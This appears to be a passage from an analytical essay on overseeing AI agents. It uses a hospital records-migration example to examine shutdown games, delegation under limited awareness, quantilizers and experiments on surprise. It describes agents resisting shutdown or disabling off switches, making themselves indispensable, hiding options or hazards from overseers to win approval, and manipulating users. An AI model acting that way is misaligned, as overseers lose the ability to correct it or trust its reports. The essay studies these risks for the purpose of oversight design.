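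According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument for deference also lapses when an AI treats its goal as settled and regards human intervention as interference rather than correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even an uncertain AI, if it has other ways to learn, might disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

*The shutdown problem* (2024) looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. It proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models a robot that can block or cause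 its own shutdown, or defer to the human, but this robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences.

### Shutdown by default and the agent's reasons to comply

Under shutdown by default, the overseer keeps the agent off unless she has positive grounds to let it act. If she would refuse any plan, her refusal is no evidence that this particular plan is bad, so it gives the agent no reason to wait. The policy has this weakness even though it seems to avoid the need to know what the agent has thought of.

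Suppose she will approve the migration only if a reviewer, who charges 1, finds no hidden connection. An agent that fully shares the hospital's interests and can bypass her would compare its options as follows.

| What the agent knows about the connection | Act at once | Wait for the review | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 20% chance of existing | −3.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| It does not exist | 8 | 7 | 0 |
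| It exists | −50 | −1 | 0 |

An agent that is unsure whether the hospital is safe has a strong reason to wait, but one that knows it is safe would rather act at once and save the fee. If the overseer rejected every plan without reviewing it, this agent would get 0 by waiting and 8 by acting, which would give it a much stronger reason to bypass her. She cannot tell an agent that knows the hospital is safe from one that is mistaken or has other aims, so she has good reason to make all of them wait. She therefore needs controls that work whether or not the agent agrees, such as withholding the passwords to the new system until she has approved the migration.

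### Stopping a half-finished migration

The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this loses no generality, which is true if everyone knows what shutdown would lead to, because one can then value the other outcomes relative to it. Garber and colleagues allow the value of shutdown to vary from state to state, though it is 0 throughout their File Deletion game. For the hospital, 0 is a fair value for refusing to start, since the old records system keeps running.

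Now suppose the agent has moved half the records when the overseer becomes uneasy. Letting it finish is still worth −3.6 in the full game. If she stops it, some wards will use the old system and some the new one. This split has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 200 that she has not foreseen, perhaps because a patient moves between wards and the second system does not show a drug allergy. Stopping is therefore worth 0.02 × (−200) = −4, which is worse than letting the agent finish.

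In her perceived game, finishing is worth 8 and stopping is worth 0. If she stops, she believes she is giving up 8 in return for safety, but she is actually choosing the slightly worse of two bad options. Stopping would be better if the chance of the loss were below 1.8%. But she knows neither the chance of the loss (2%) nor its size (200), and the precautionary principle doesn't help her because neither option is secure.

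She could still gain a lot from a review. If the reviewer found no connection, finishing would be worth 8. If he found one, stopping would be worth −4, compared with −50 for finishing. Reviewing first has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−4) − 1 = 4.6, as long as the hospital can run safely while he looks. If the agent has to stop during the review, the patients face the danger of a divided system until it ends.

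The agent may see the danger in stopping when the overseer does not. An agent that shares her interests might then ask her to let it finish, but so might one that only wants to complete its task. She will find it hard to tell the two apart in the middle of a migration. It is easier to settle how to stop before the work begins, while refusal is still worth 0 and the agent has not made anyone depend on it.

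For example, the hospital could keep the old system up to date until every ward had moved, so that stopping the agent meant going back to a system the staff knew. If this reduced the chance of the loss from 2% to 0.1%, stopping would be worth −0.2 instead of −4. The overseer would have to arrange this from the start, because she could not add it once half the old records were out of date.

### What a default-off design requires of the overseer

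Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what has to be true of a human and an AI for shutdown to protect her. They use three conditions:

- Obedience: if she requests shutdown, the AI and any other agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: she requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, letting the AI continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
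- Caution: shutting the AI down has an expected utility of at least 0.

They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that she is vigilant. Their Proposition 6 states that such an AI gives her an expected utility of at least 0. She requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the AI obeys, so the result is no worse than always shutting down. Caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

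An overseer who always requests shutdown can be vigilant without knowing anything about the AI. This is the main reason for someone who suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete to choose a default-off design. Carey and Everitt calculate expected utility from how the AI will really behave, not from what the overseer has thought of. When the hospital overseer approves the migration because she values it at 8, its expected utility given her information is −3.6, so she is not vigilant, although she believes she is. She would be vigilant if she refused, but she would give up the migration in the four out of five hospitals where it would be worth 8. A reliable review lets her approve it in those hospitals and remain vigilant.

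The half-finished migration does not meet the caution condition. Since finishing is worth −3.6 and stopping −4, a vigilant overseer need not stop the agent, and an obedient agent would carry on. Carey and Everitt included caution because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The hospital's agent has become indispensable just by being halfway through its work. Without caution, obedience and vigilance ensure only that the overseer does no worse than −4.

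Carey and Everitt warn that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Ideally, they say, an AI that shuts down would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. An overseer who relies on shutdown therefore needs staff who can take over at any time while the AI is running.

She cannot establish caution by calculation, just as she cannot establish vigilance that way, because stopping has no downside in the game she perceives. It would help if the hospital rehearsed by stopping the agent partway through migrations of test records and seeing what went wrong. But she would need about 150 rehearsals without a serious problem to be 95% confident that the chance of a serious problem was below 2%, and the rehearsals would not include real patients moving between wards.

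Obedience also takes work to establish. If the agent has set other programs to copy records, stopping the agent may leave them running. Carey and Everitt find that three earlier ways of designing an AI to accept shutdown can each fail. One of them, utility indifference, compensates the AI for being shut down so that it has no reason to resist, but the AI may still create other agents that do not shut down. Their own method requires the AI to meet the three conditions. Designers could apply it directly only if they knew the human's utility function, and then they could build an AI to maximise that function instead. An overseer has to find out what else the agent has set running and make sure she can stop that too.

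An AI can stop exactly when the human would really want it to and still ignore her instructions. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that does this by manipulating its user into giving the wrong instruction and then doing the opposite. If she came to care about being obeyed, it would still ignore her. They prove that an AI continues to serve a human through such changes in what she cares about, as long as the changes don't make her less vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The same reasoning favours obedience when an overseer's awareness may grow. If an engineer tells the overseer about the pump connection halfway through the migration, she needs the AI to follow her new instruction rather than its earlier estimate of what she wanted.

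The overseer also has to be present to give the instruction. Carey and Everitt list the need for constant supervision as a drawback of shutdown instructability. An approval that stays in force overnight leaves the agent on by default, and if something unexpected happened at three in the morning, nobody would be ready to withdraw it. She could make each approval expire after a few hours, but the agent would then stop partway through its work unless she renewed it, so she would have to time every expiry for a point where stopping was safe.

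## Models of limited deference to a more aware party

An overseer who cannot watch an agent constantly has to let it make some decisions. She may also want to let it decide because an agent that has thought of possibilities she hasn't is of little use if she makes every choice. Garber and colleagues proved that when an assistant and a human share a payoff, the assistant never needs to wait for the human if her observations add nothing to its own. Bounded deference, with limits set in advance, is meant for an overseer who cannot assume a shared payoff.

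### A list of permitted actions

Economists study this arrangement as delegation. A principal, who has the authority, permits a set of actions, and a better-informed agent picks one of them. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, add a principal who is unaware of some of the available actions. Their game has three steps:

1. The agent tells the principal about as many further actions as he likes.
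2. She permits some of the actions she now knows of.
3. He learns which action suits the circumstances and picks a permitted one.

Actions lie on a scale, and the agent always prefers a higher one than the principal does. The principal understands any action the agent reveals, and neither can pay the other.

Suppose an AI agent knows many methods of moving hospital records, which differ in speed. After inspecting the servers, it will prefer one, whose speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best method for the hospital is always 10 points slower than the one the agent prefers. The hospital's loss is the square of the difference in speed between the method used and the best one for the hospital.

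If the overseer chose a method herself, without the agent's inspection, she would pick 40 and lose 833 on average. If she let the agent choose freely, she would lose 10² = 100. If she knew every method, she could reduce her average loss to 86.7 by permitting all speeds up to 80 and none above. She would set the cap at 80 because, when the agent's favourite speed is above 80, it averages 90 and the hospital's best speed averages 80.

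Suppose she has never heard of the methods with speeds near 80. The agent does best to hide the methods with speeds between about 72 and 88 and reveal the rest. She will permit speeds up to 72 and must decide whether to permit 88 as well. When the agent would use 88, the hospital's best speed averages 80, equally far from 72 and 88, so she is just willing to permit it. She would have refused if she had known about 80. Her average loss rises to 95.4, so the agent has removed about two thirds of the benefit of the cap.

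The agent also loses from this, because it can no longer use speeds between 72 and 80. But it loses very little by using a method slightly off its favourite, and much more under a cap of 80, which holds it well below its favourite when it wants to go fastest. Auster and Pavoni show that, for preferences of this form, the agent hides more when its preferences differ more from the principal's.

They also report some evidence from a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. The less knowledgeable investors said that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. This fits the model, although the data are self-reported and advisers may have other reasons to offer beginners fewer products.

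If the overseer already knows of the method at 80, the agent gains nothing by hiding any others, so it reveals them all. Her own research is therefore most useful near the limit she would set. If the agent offers her some very careful plans and one bold one, she should find out what plans lie between them before she permits the bold one.

She should also list the actions the agent may take, rather than those it may not. If she lists only prohibitions, the agent can take any action she has never heard of, so it has no reason to tell her about any. She could instead permit "any method with a speed of up to 80", whether or not she can name the method. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding methods. However, Auster and Pavoni warn that an indirect description may hurt the principal in ways that depend on details she is unaware of. For example, a method with a speed of 75 might send its data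 through the network that the infusion pumps use.

A list of permitted actions has a more basic weakness for the hospital overseer. Auster and Pavoni's principal is unaware of some actions, whereas the overseer is unaware of a consequence. She knows what "migrate the records" means, so she could put it on her list and still lose 590.

### Letting the agent ask for more

An overseer who suspects that her list is too short might add a clause that lets the agent propose further actions later, subject to her consent. Auster and Pavoni call this renegotiation. The clause allows her to use actions she cannot yet describe, without approving them blindly.

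Suppose the overseer has permitted speeds up to 72 and also 88, and after its inspection the agent proposes a method with a speed of 78. She infers that it prefers 78 to everything on her list. If she had known of every method, she would also have asked why it did not propose 77 or 79, and could have worked out exactly which speed it most prefers and insisted on something slower. She cannot do this with methods she has never heard of, so she accepts. On average she gains from accepting proposals between 72 and 88, although she should refuse some of them.

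The drawback is that the agent now has a reason to reveal less at the start. A wider gap raises the highest speed she will permit, and the agent can get the methods inside the gap approved later, so it makes the gap as wide as her ignorance allows. The result depends on how close the nearest method she already knows is to 80.

| Distance from 80 to the nearest method she knows | Average loss without the clause | Average loss with the clause | Highest speed permitted with the clause |
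|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 80 |
| 5 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 85 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 90 |
| 15 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 95 |
| 20 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 100 |

The clause helps her if the distance is below about 12 points. At 20 points, the agent can use every method it could want, so her limit has no effect. The clause therefore does most harm to the overseer who knows least, although it seems designed for someone aware of her own ignorance. She can tell roughly which case she is in, because the figure of 80 depends on the agent's bias and on how its favourites are distributed, and she can estimate it without knowing the hidden methods.

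In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal has no reliable idea how often each circumstance will arise, so she chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from what she would have achieved with full information. The best rule lets the agent either take a default action or choose freely from a range of higher actions, with a gap between the two, and she randomises where these limits fall. An agent whose interests partly match hers will cross the gap only when the circumstances call for a large change. A hospital could use the same idea by letting an agent either leave a struggling server alone or move the whole ward to a backup, with no small adjustments in between. But this principal can describe every circumstance and only lacks the probabilities, so her problem is ambiguity rather than unawareness.

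### When silence is bad news

The overseer would need fewer limits if she could count on the agent to tell her what it knows. Economists have a well-known argument that she often can, provided the agent can prove what it says.

Suppose a supplier sells migration software with a grade from D to A. A hospital that knows the grade buys 10 licences for grade D, 20 for C, 30 for B and 40 for A. The supplier wants to sell as many licences as possible. It can prove that the grade falls within some range, but it cannot make false claims. A supplier with an A will prove it and sell 40. A supplier that doesn't prove an A therefore doesn't have one, so a supplier with a B will want to prove that, and the same reasoning then applies to C. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the hospital ends up reading any vague statement as the worst grade consistent with it, and it learns the true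 grade every time.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, show that the argument depends on the buyer being cautious, meaning that she gives some probability to every seller strategy she has not yet ruled out. Without this requirement, a buyer who heard "B or better" could assume an A, and the seller would have no need to be precise.

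Caution is not enough if the buyer doesn't know what the seller could have disclosed. In their example, a product has two features and the buyer is aware of only one. Suppose the hospital knows that migration software can be reliable or unreliable, but has never considered that it might also write to connected devices. This feature saves the staff work if the software is reliable, but is dangerous if it isn't.

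| Software | Licences bought if the hospital knows of both features | Licences bought if it knows only of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, writes to devices | 10 | 20 |
| Unreliable, does not write to devices | 20 | 20 |
| Reliable, does not write to devices | 30 | 30 |
| Reliable, writes to devices | 40 | 30 |

A supplier with the best product will mention the devices, because that raises its sales from 30 to 40. A supplier with the worst product will prove only that the software is unreliable, and sell 20 licences instead of 10. The hospital does not find this supplier's silence about devices suspicious, because it does not know there was anything to mention. When the hospital hears of a new feature, the news is likely to be good.

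In the pump case, an agent that wants the overseer's approval would have even less reason to speak. She already values the migration as if there were no hidden connection, so the agent gains nothing by mentioning pumps, even if it can prove that this hospital is safe.

An overseer who has just learned of one new possibility may suspect that the agent is withholding others. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) makes this point about a principal whose agent reveals some possibilities to her. The model's principal can do nothing about her suspicion, but the paper suggests asking other experts or designing rules that give everyone a reason to share what they are aware of.

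A second opinion could help. In the earlier example of an agent that writes its own review, the review was worth having only if it had at least a 46% chance of revealing a connection that existed. A single report with a 30% chance falls short, but at least one of two independent reports with that chance would reveal the connection 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. That is just enough if the second report takes no extra time or money. But two copies of the same AI system would probably miss the same things, and two systems with the same interest in approval would leave out the same things. The overseer would do better to give the second system a reason to find omissions in the first one's report.

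### What awareness is worth compared with information

Even an honest agent has limited time, so the overseer may have to choose between asking it what she has overlooked and asking it to find out more about what she already has in mind. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin 2013) compares the benefits of awareness and information. The value of awareness is what a person gains on average by taking every state into account when she chooses. The value of information is what she then gains by learning which state is actual.

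Suppose a hospital will suffer either a power cut or a network failure, with equal probability, and being fully prepared for whichever happens is worth 2. The overseer has thought only of power cuts, so she prepares fully for them and gains 1 on average. How much she would gain from learning that the network could fail depends on how the two kinds of preparation are related.

- If they compete for the same budget, any split is worth 1 on average, so knowing about network failures gains her nothing. A forecast of which failure will happen would raise the average to 2.
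- If she can prepare for both at no extra cost, awareness alone raises the average to 2, and a forecast adds nothing.
- If she can reach 1.5 in both cases at once, awareness and the forecast are worth 0.5 each.

The two values add up to 1 every time. Quiggin proves that for any number of states the sum is

Σ(s) π(s) × (1 − π(s)) × y∗(s)

where π(s) is the probability of state s and y∗(s) is the most she could gain in it. This assumes that she starts out aware of only one state, and is aware of s with probability π(s). For the hospital it gives 2 × (½ × ½ × 2) = 1. Since the sum doesn't depend on how the preparations are related, a higher value of awareness always means a lower value of information. The abstract of the published version, Quiggin (2016), adds the qualification that this holds "except for scale effects".

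The overseer should first ask the agent to name hazards that take few resources to guard against, because knowing about a hazard helps most in those cases. When guarding against one hazard leaves fewer resources for guarding against another, she needs the agent to find out which is real.

In the migration case, if the overseer learned that hidden connections can exist, and learned their probability and cost, she would refuse, and her result would rise from −3.6 to 0. Awareness alone is therefore worth 3.6 to her. A free inspection would then raise her result from 0 to 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The order matters because information can have negative value for someone who is unaware, as Galanis (2015) finds in *The value of information under unawareness*. It had negative value for the overseer whose accurate report on the known fault led her to approve a bad plan.

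### Reading the agent's plan against it

An agent that writes its own plan also chooses the words that set its limits. Courts face a similar problem with insurance policies and have long resolved ambiguous terms against the party that drafted them, a doctrine called *contra proferentem*. In *Object-Based Unawareness*, Board and Chung (2022) offer a justification based on unawareness.

Suppose an insurance policy pays out if "the basement is flooded". Everyone would call a basement under deep water flooded, but people disagree about one that is merely wet. A court that interprets the policy against the insurer makes the insurer pay in both cases, while a court that favours the insurer makes it pay only for deep water.

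If both parties are aware of the same things, Board and Chung find no reason to prefer either court. A homeowner who needs cover only for deep water gets it from the second court, and one who needs cover only for wetness can get it from the first with a policy that pays when the basement is "not flooded". In general, if a policy covers a set of cases under one doctrine, a policy with the opposite wording covers all the remaining cases under the other doctrine. So neither doctrine makes more kinds of cover possible. Lawyers since Francis Bacon have argued that reading against the drafter encourages clear drafting, but Board and Chung reply that an insurer can charge more for a clearer policy under either doctrine.

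Unawareness changes this only if the customer still doesn't understand a term after reading it. Board and Chung give the example of pet insurance that covers diseases such as balanoposthitis and tracheobronchitis. A customer who has heard of neither disease and is offered cover for one can infer that the insurer has probably chosen the one that is cheaper to treat. He may then turn down a policy that would have benefited both sides, much as the suspicious buyer refused the speculative trade. Board and Chung conclude that when the customer knows the insurer is aware of more than he is, reading the contract against the drafter minimises the chance that he refuses it for fear of exploitation.

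An overseer could apply the doctrine to an AI agent's plan by treating an action as permitted only if every reasonable reading of the plan permits it. Suppose the plan allows the agent to "restart attached equipment where necessary". If some readers would count infusion pumps as attached equipment and others wouldn't, the agent is not permitted to restart them. The overseer does not have to think of pumps when she approves the plan, as long as someone notices the ambiguity before the agent acts on it.

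That last condition is harder to meet than in insurance. A court reads the policy after the flood and can order the insurer to pay. An AI agent interprets its plan while carrying it out, and nobody can compensate a patient for a fatal dose. The overseer needs either an agent that applies the strict reading to itself or a technical control that blocks doubtful actions until someone rules on them. The doctrine also doesn't help with terms that are clear to engineers but that she doesn't understand.

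Horton (2009) wrote in *Flipping the Script* that judges had struggled to explain the strict version of the doctrine and that American states were beginning to abandon it. He attributed this to confusion about its normative basis.

### Picking at random from trusted plans

All these limits require the overseer to describe actions, speeds or readings of a plan. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the harm from an agent's choice without any description of that harm. The problem is that an agent that maximises a utility function may find unintended solutions if the function leaves out something its operators care about, according to the abstract in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a research fellow. For example, an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

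A quantilizer starts from a set of plans that people trust, each with a probability of being chosen. It ranks the plans by how good they look, then picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1%, it picks from the top hundredth, and if q is 100%, it imitates the trusted set.

To see what this guarantees, let γ(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted set and c(a) its hidden cost, which nobody has thought of and which is never negative. A quantilizer picks a plan from the best fraction with probability γ(a) / q and never picks any other, so it makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as before. Therefore

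Expected hidden cost ≤ Σ(a) [γ(a) / q] × c(a) = (average hidden cost of the trusted set) / q

Suppose experienced engineers have written 12,000 migration plans, all equally likely to be chosen. One has a hidden flaw that would cause a loss of 600, and the others have none, so the average loss is 600 / 12,000 = 0.05. An agent that always took the best-looking plan would lose 600 if that plan were the flawed one. Suppose the agent instead picks at random from the best-looking fraction q of the plans. At q = 1% it picks from 120 plans, so its average loss is at most 600 / 120 = 5. At q = 0.5% it picks from 60, and the bound is 10. If the best plans look to be worth about 8, the overseer can be sure of an average gain at 1% but not at 0.5%. To be sure of one, she has to keep q above 0.05 / 8, or about 0.6%.

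A larger q may serve her much better. Suppose the apparent values of the plans are spread evenly from 0 to 8.

| Fraction q | Average apparent value | Bound on the hidden cost | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 0.10 | 5.90 |
| 10% | 7.60 | 0.50 | 7.10 |
| 1% | 7.96 | 5.00 | 2.96 |
| 0.5% | 7.98 | 10.00 | −2.02 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 11%. Being more selective adds very little apparent value and exposes her to far more hidden harm.

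The bound does not depend on the ranking, so it would hold even if an agent with other aims deliberately put the flawed plan first, as long as the agent could not change the trusted set or influence the random draw. This makes a quantilizer attractive to an overseer who wants to use the agent's judgement but doubts its motives, although a dishonest ranking could still lower the apparent value she gets.

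However, the guarantee is only as good as the trusted set. In the original hospital case, the overseer values the migration at 8 but it is worth −3.6, so she overvalues it by 11.6. If none of the engineers knew about the pump connection, she overvalues every one of their plans by that amount. The quantilizer's loss is then 11.6 whatever q is, and at q = 1% the bound is 1,160, which is too loose to be useful. Random choice protects her only from flaws that are rare among the trusted plans, and plans that were safe in other hospitals may all be unsafe in this one.

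The average hidden cost is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 plan in 12,000 has such a flaw, the overseer would need to see about 36,000 plans carried out without one. She also cannot let unexpected benefits offset the costs in the average, because the agent might select the costly plans and leave the beneficial ones.

The bound weakens when the agent makes several choices in a row. If it picks from the top 10% at each of three steps, it can make a particular sequence of steps 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as the engineers would have made it. If the average hidden cost per sequence is 0.05, the bound is then 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. The overseer could avoid this by having the agent choose a complete plan at the start, but the agent could not then adapt to what it found.

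### Agents that hand decisions back

An agent could also decide for itself when it has reached the limit of what it can safely do. The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 judges a plan by its worst result under any world model the agent still considers plausible. It can leave a decision to a mentor, who may be human.

Suppose the migration agent takes two models of the hospital seriously, one with a hidden pump connection and one without. The migration is worth −50 in the first and 8 in the second. A pessimistic agent uses the −50 and hands the decision to the overseer. If it doesn't also tell her about the possible connection, she considers only the possibilities she knows about, values the migration at 8 and approves it. The agent's caution then achieves nothing, because the overseer is aware of less than the agent.

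She can avoid this by treating the request itself as a reason for care. If she orders the independent review whenever the agent asks, the result is 5.4 on average, the same as under the Modified Form of the precautionary principle. The agent then improves on that rule by asking only when it needs to. Suppose it can correctly rule out a connection in half of the hospitals that have none. It goes ahead in those, which saves the fee, and the average rises to

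0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × (−1) = 5.8

This gain of 0.4 is small compared with the loss from a mistake. Each time the agent wrongly rules out a connection and goes ahead, the hospital gets −50 on average, instead of losing 1 to a review. The gain disappears if the agent makes this mistake in more than about 4% of the hospitals that have a connection. An agent whose models include no such connection would make it in all of them.

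The overseer cannot inspect the agent's models for a possibility she has never thought of. She could ask engineers to plant many kinds of hidden connections in test systems, without telling her or the agent what they were, and count how often the agent went ahead without asking. The agent would have to stop and ask in every one of about 75 tests for her to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 4%, and that figure would cover only the kinds of connection the engineers had thought of planting.

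## Experiments on people facing surprises and on reviewers assisted by AI

Planting hidden connections in test systems would show how an AI agent behaves, but every rule for using the agent also depends on the overseer, who has to take past surprises seriously, allow for outcomes she cannot name, and understand what a review finds. Economists have tested how people deal with surprises, mostly by having students bet small sums on lotteries and urns. Other experiments have measured how well people judge answers or computer code when an AI helps them, and how easily an AI changes their minds.

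### Taking risks after a surprise

Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, gave 508 people at Maastricht University a series of choices between a lottery and a sure sum of money. The three main groups had about 100 people each, and all of them faced the same lottery for the first 16 choices.

| Outcome | −€20 | −€1 | Twix chocolate bar | €6 | €8 | €10 | €14 |
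|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 37.9% | 7% |

One group saw everything in this table, and another saw the outcomes but not their chances. The third group saw no chances and, at first, only the four largest sums. The experimenters told this group that its list was incomplete, and added −€1 to the screen at the sixth choice, the chocolate bar at the eleventh and −€20 at the sixteenth, or earlier if the participant drew one of them.

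All three groups then faced the same 16 choices about simpler lotteries with two outcomes each, and the screen showed every outcome and its chance. People who had started with full information took the lottery 9.63 times out of 16 on average. The average was 9.17 for those who had not seen the chances and 8.91 for those who had started with an incomplete list.

That difference is less than one choice in 16, but people also changed which lotteries they took. Mengel and colleagues estimated how strongly the spread of a lottery's outcomes, measured by the standard deviation, deterred each group. The estimated weight on spread was 0.32 with full information, 0.48 without the chances and 0.59 with the incomplete list. People who had been through the incomplete list avoided widely spread lotteries more than the others, but took lotteries with little spread more often. The gap between 0.48 and 0.59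 was just short of significant at the usual 5% level, though it was clearer in the last eight choices.

For another 85 people, the experimenters replaced −€20 with +€20. The ranking of the groups stayed the same, and Mengel and colleagues conclude that both good and bad surprises make people more averse to risk. But the lottery still included the −€1 outcome, so these people had an unpleasant surprise too.

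Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, expected a similar effect but did not find one. Their 437 participants at the University of California, Davis, made 16 choices about one lottery, 16 about a second lottery, and then the original 16 again. They could therefore compare each person's choices before and after the second lottery, and also compare them with the choices of people in other groups.

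The middle lottery paid $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25. Five groups saw different amounts of information about it:

- everything
- only the three highest payments, with no hint of any others
- the three highest payments and a question mark for each hidden one
- the three highest payments and a sign that there were more, without their number
- all five payments, without the likelihoods of the two lowest

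The screen showed likelihoods in relative terms, such as "twice as likely", because percentages that added up to less than 100 would have revealed the gap. When someone drew a hidden payment, a red message announced the surprise, and the payment stayed on the screen from then on.

People who had no hint of the hidden payments were in much the same position as the hospital overseer. The lottery was worth $13 on average, but the three payments they could see, weighted by their likelihoods, made it look like

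(12 × 14 + 12 × 20 + 1 × 25) / 25 = $17.32

This is more than $16.50, the highest sure payment on offer. A participant who maximised expected value would have taken the lottery every time until a surprise led her to correct her estimate.

After this experience, participants valued the original lottery much as the control group did. Ma and Schipper report no significant effects, but in their results missing likelihoods made a significant difference among the 138 people whose choices were consistent both before and after the middle phase. Hidden payments made no significant difference, even in this group.

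The result is weak evidence that surprises don't change people's attitudes to risk. About two thirds of the participants contradicted themselves in at least one of the two phases, for example by accepting a sure payment and later turning down a larger one, and such inconsistency can hide an effect. Ma and Schipper doubt that they missed one, since the groups' average valuations were all about $7. But those averages are hard to interpret, because the paper's method should not produce valuations below the lowest sure payment, which was $9. Ma and Schipper also call their test weak because it used only one lottery, in which nobody could lose money. A reviewer pointed out that the question marks were to the right of the known payments, which might have suggested larger sums.

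Ma and Schipper suggest why their results conflict with those of Mengel and colleagues. In the earlier experiment, the first lottery had seven outcomes and the later ones had two. People who had just learned that a list could be incomplete may have suspected that the later lists were incomplete too, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. If so, their taste for risk did not change, and they were guarding against more surprises.

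Ma and Schipper treat this possibility as a flaw in the design, but it would be the more important finding for an overseer. It would mean that people do generalise from past surprises, as Grant and Quiggin say a sensible person should, even if nothing was hidden this time. Her taste for risk matters less, because the case for a review rests on her belief that something may be missing. The experiments by Becker and his co-authors come closer to measuring that belief.

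### How much room people leave for the unseen

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people follow reverse Bayesianism, the rule that discovering a new possibility should not change the relative likelihoods of the old ones. A 2022 version of the paper describes two experiments in detail.

In one experiment, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched an assistant draw 20 balls from an urn, putting each one back. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the participants did not know how many of each there were. Each token was worth 5 cents. The participants estimated the chance of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed that it contained a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. The participants then estimated the chances again.

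On average, the ratio between the two original estimates hardly changed. The mean change was below 0.04 in all four versions of the experiment and was statistically significant in only one. Of the 343 people whose ratios Becker and colleagues could compare, 68 kept exactly the same ratio. The others raised or lowered it, usually slightly, and their errors roughly cancelled out.

The urn is an easy case for the rule because the participants knew that the new urn contained no 80s or 190s, so pouring in the new balls could not change the proportion of one to the other. Steele and Stefánsson's objection concerns discoveries that do bear on the old possibilities. The 2025 version reports that if a change of regime is possible, so that the old relationships may no longer hold, people eventually give up their old picture and adopt a completely different one. The delay could be serious in a hospital,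 where the first few decisions after the discovery may be the harmful ones.

The same experiment measured whether people expected anything new. Their estimates for the two prizes did not have to add up to 100%, and any shortfall was the chance they gave to prizes they had not seen. The experimenters had warned 193 participants that new kinds of balls might be added at any point, and had told the other 151 that the urn held exactly two prizes.

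| Group | Left room before the second urn appeared | Left room afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of possible new prizes (193 people) | 6 | 27 |
| Told there were exactly two prizes (151 people) | 4 | 17 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that people generally do not expect outcomes they have neither seen nor heard about. This may be too strong for the people who were warned. The experimenters also asked everyone for the lowest price at which they would give up a draw from the urn. Those who were warned wanted about 138 tokens in one version and 135 in the other, while the others wanted about 110. The warning seems to have affected them, although their estimates of the chances left no room for new prizes. They may have taken the question about chances to refer to the urn as it stood, and nobody asked them directly about unseen prizes.

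The higher prices also suggest that people were hopeful rather than fearful about the unknown. Becker and colleagues caution that asking for a selling price tends to produce higher valuations of uncertain things. Participants also had little to fear, since even the worst new prize was worth 75 cents. But the result counts against assuming that an overseer will become more careful merely because someone tells her that her list may be incomplete.

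In the second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked explicitly about unseen outcomes. Each of 174 people at the University of Warwick drew 30 marbles, again with replacement, from each of four virtual urns of 100. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour they had seen, and how many of colours they had not. The researchers had planned for 300 participants, but the pandemic prevented this.

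The ratios between known colours again stayed roughly constant on average. This supports the rule less strongly than the first experiment did, because a button let people re-enter their previous estimates, and many of those whose ratios stayed the same had not changed any estimate.

The estimates for unseen colours fell as people drew more marbles, though about a third of participants still expected another colour after the last draw. Becker and colleagues describe the decline as growing complacency. It did little harm here, because the rarest colours each made up 12 marbles in 100, and 30 draws will turn up such a colour about 98% of the time. In the hospital case, the loss of 600 would more likely than not still be undiscovered after thirty migrations, so an overseer who relaxed at the same pace would often do so too early.

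Half of the participants started with an urn of two colours and the other half with an urn of four. Becker and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how much room they left for new colours in later urns. In this setting, at least, people did not apply what they had seen in one urn to the next.

People also raised their estimates after a new colour appeared: their estimate for it plus what they still allowed for unseen colours came to significantly more than they had previously allowed for "any other colour". Part of this increase is reasonable, because drawing a marble is evidence that there are others like it. But psychologists have long observed that people give a category more weight when someone spells out its contents, and Becker and colleagues interpret the increase as an example of this. An overseer who assigns a number to a catch-all state by intuition should therefore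 suspect that it is too low. She should also expect to overreact somewhat when an AI starts naming particular hazards.

### Small stakes and neutral surprises

Participants earned roughly €18 on average in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and $18 in Ma and Schipper's. In Mengel and colleagues' experiment, nobody lost more than €1 of a €4 fee. These amounts may be enough to make people concentrate, but we can't infer from such experiments how a manager behaves when a surprise might kill a patient, or when stopping a project would embarrass her in front of her employer. Ma and Schipper doubt that a hidden payment in a lottery resembles a life-changing experience, and they cite field studies in which people became more averse to risk after violence or war.

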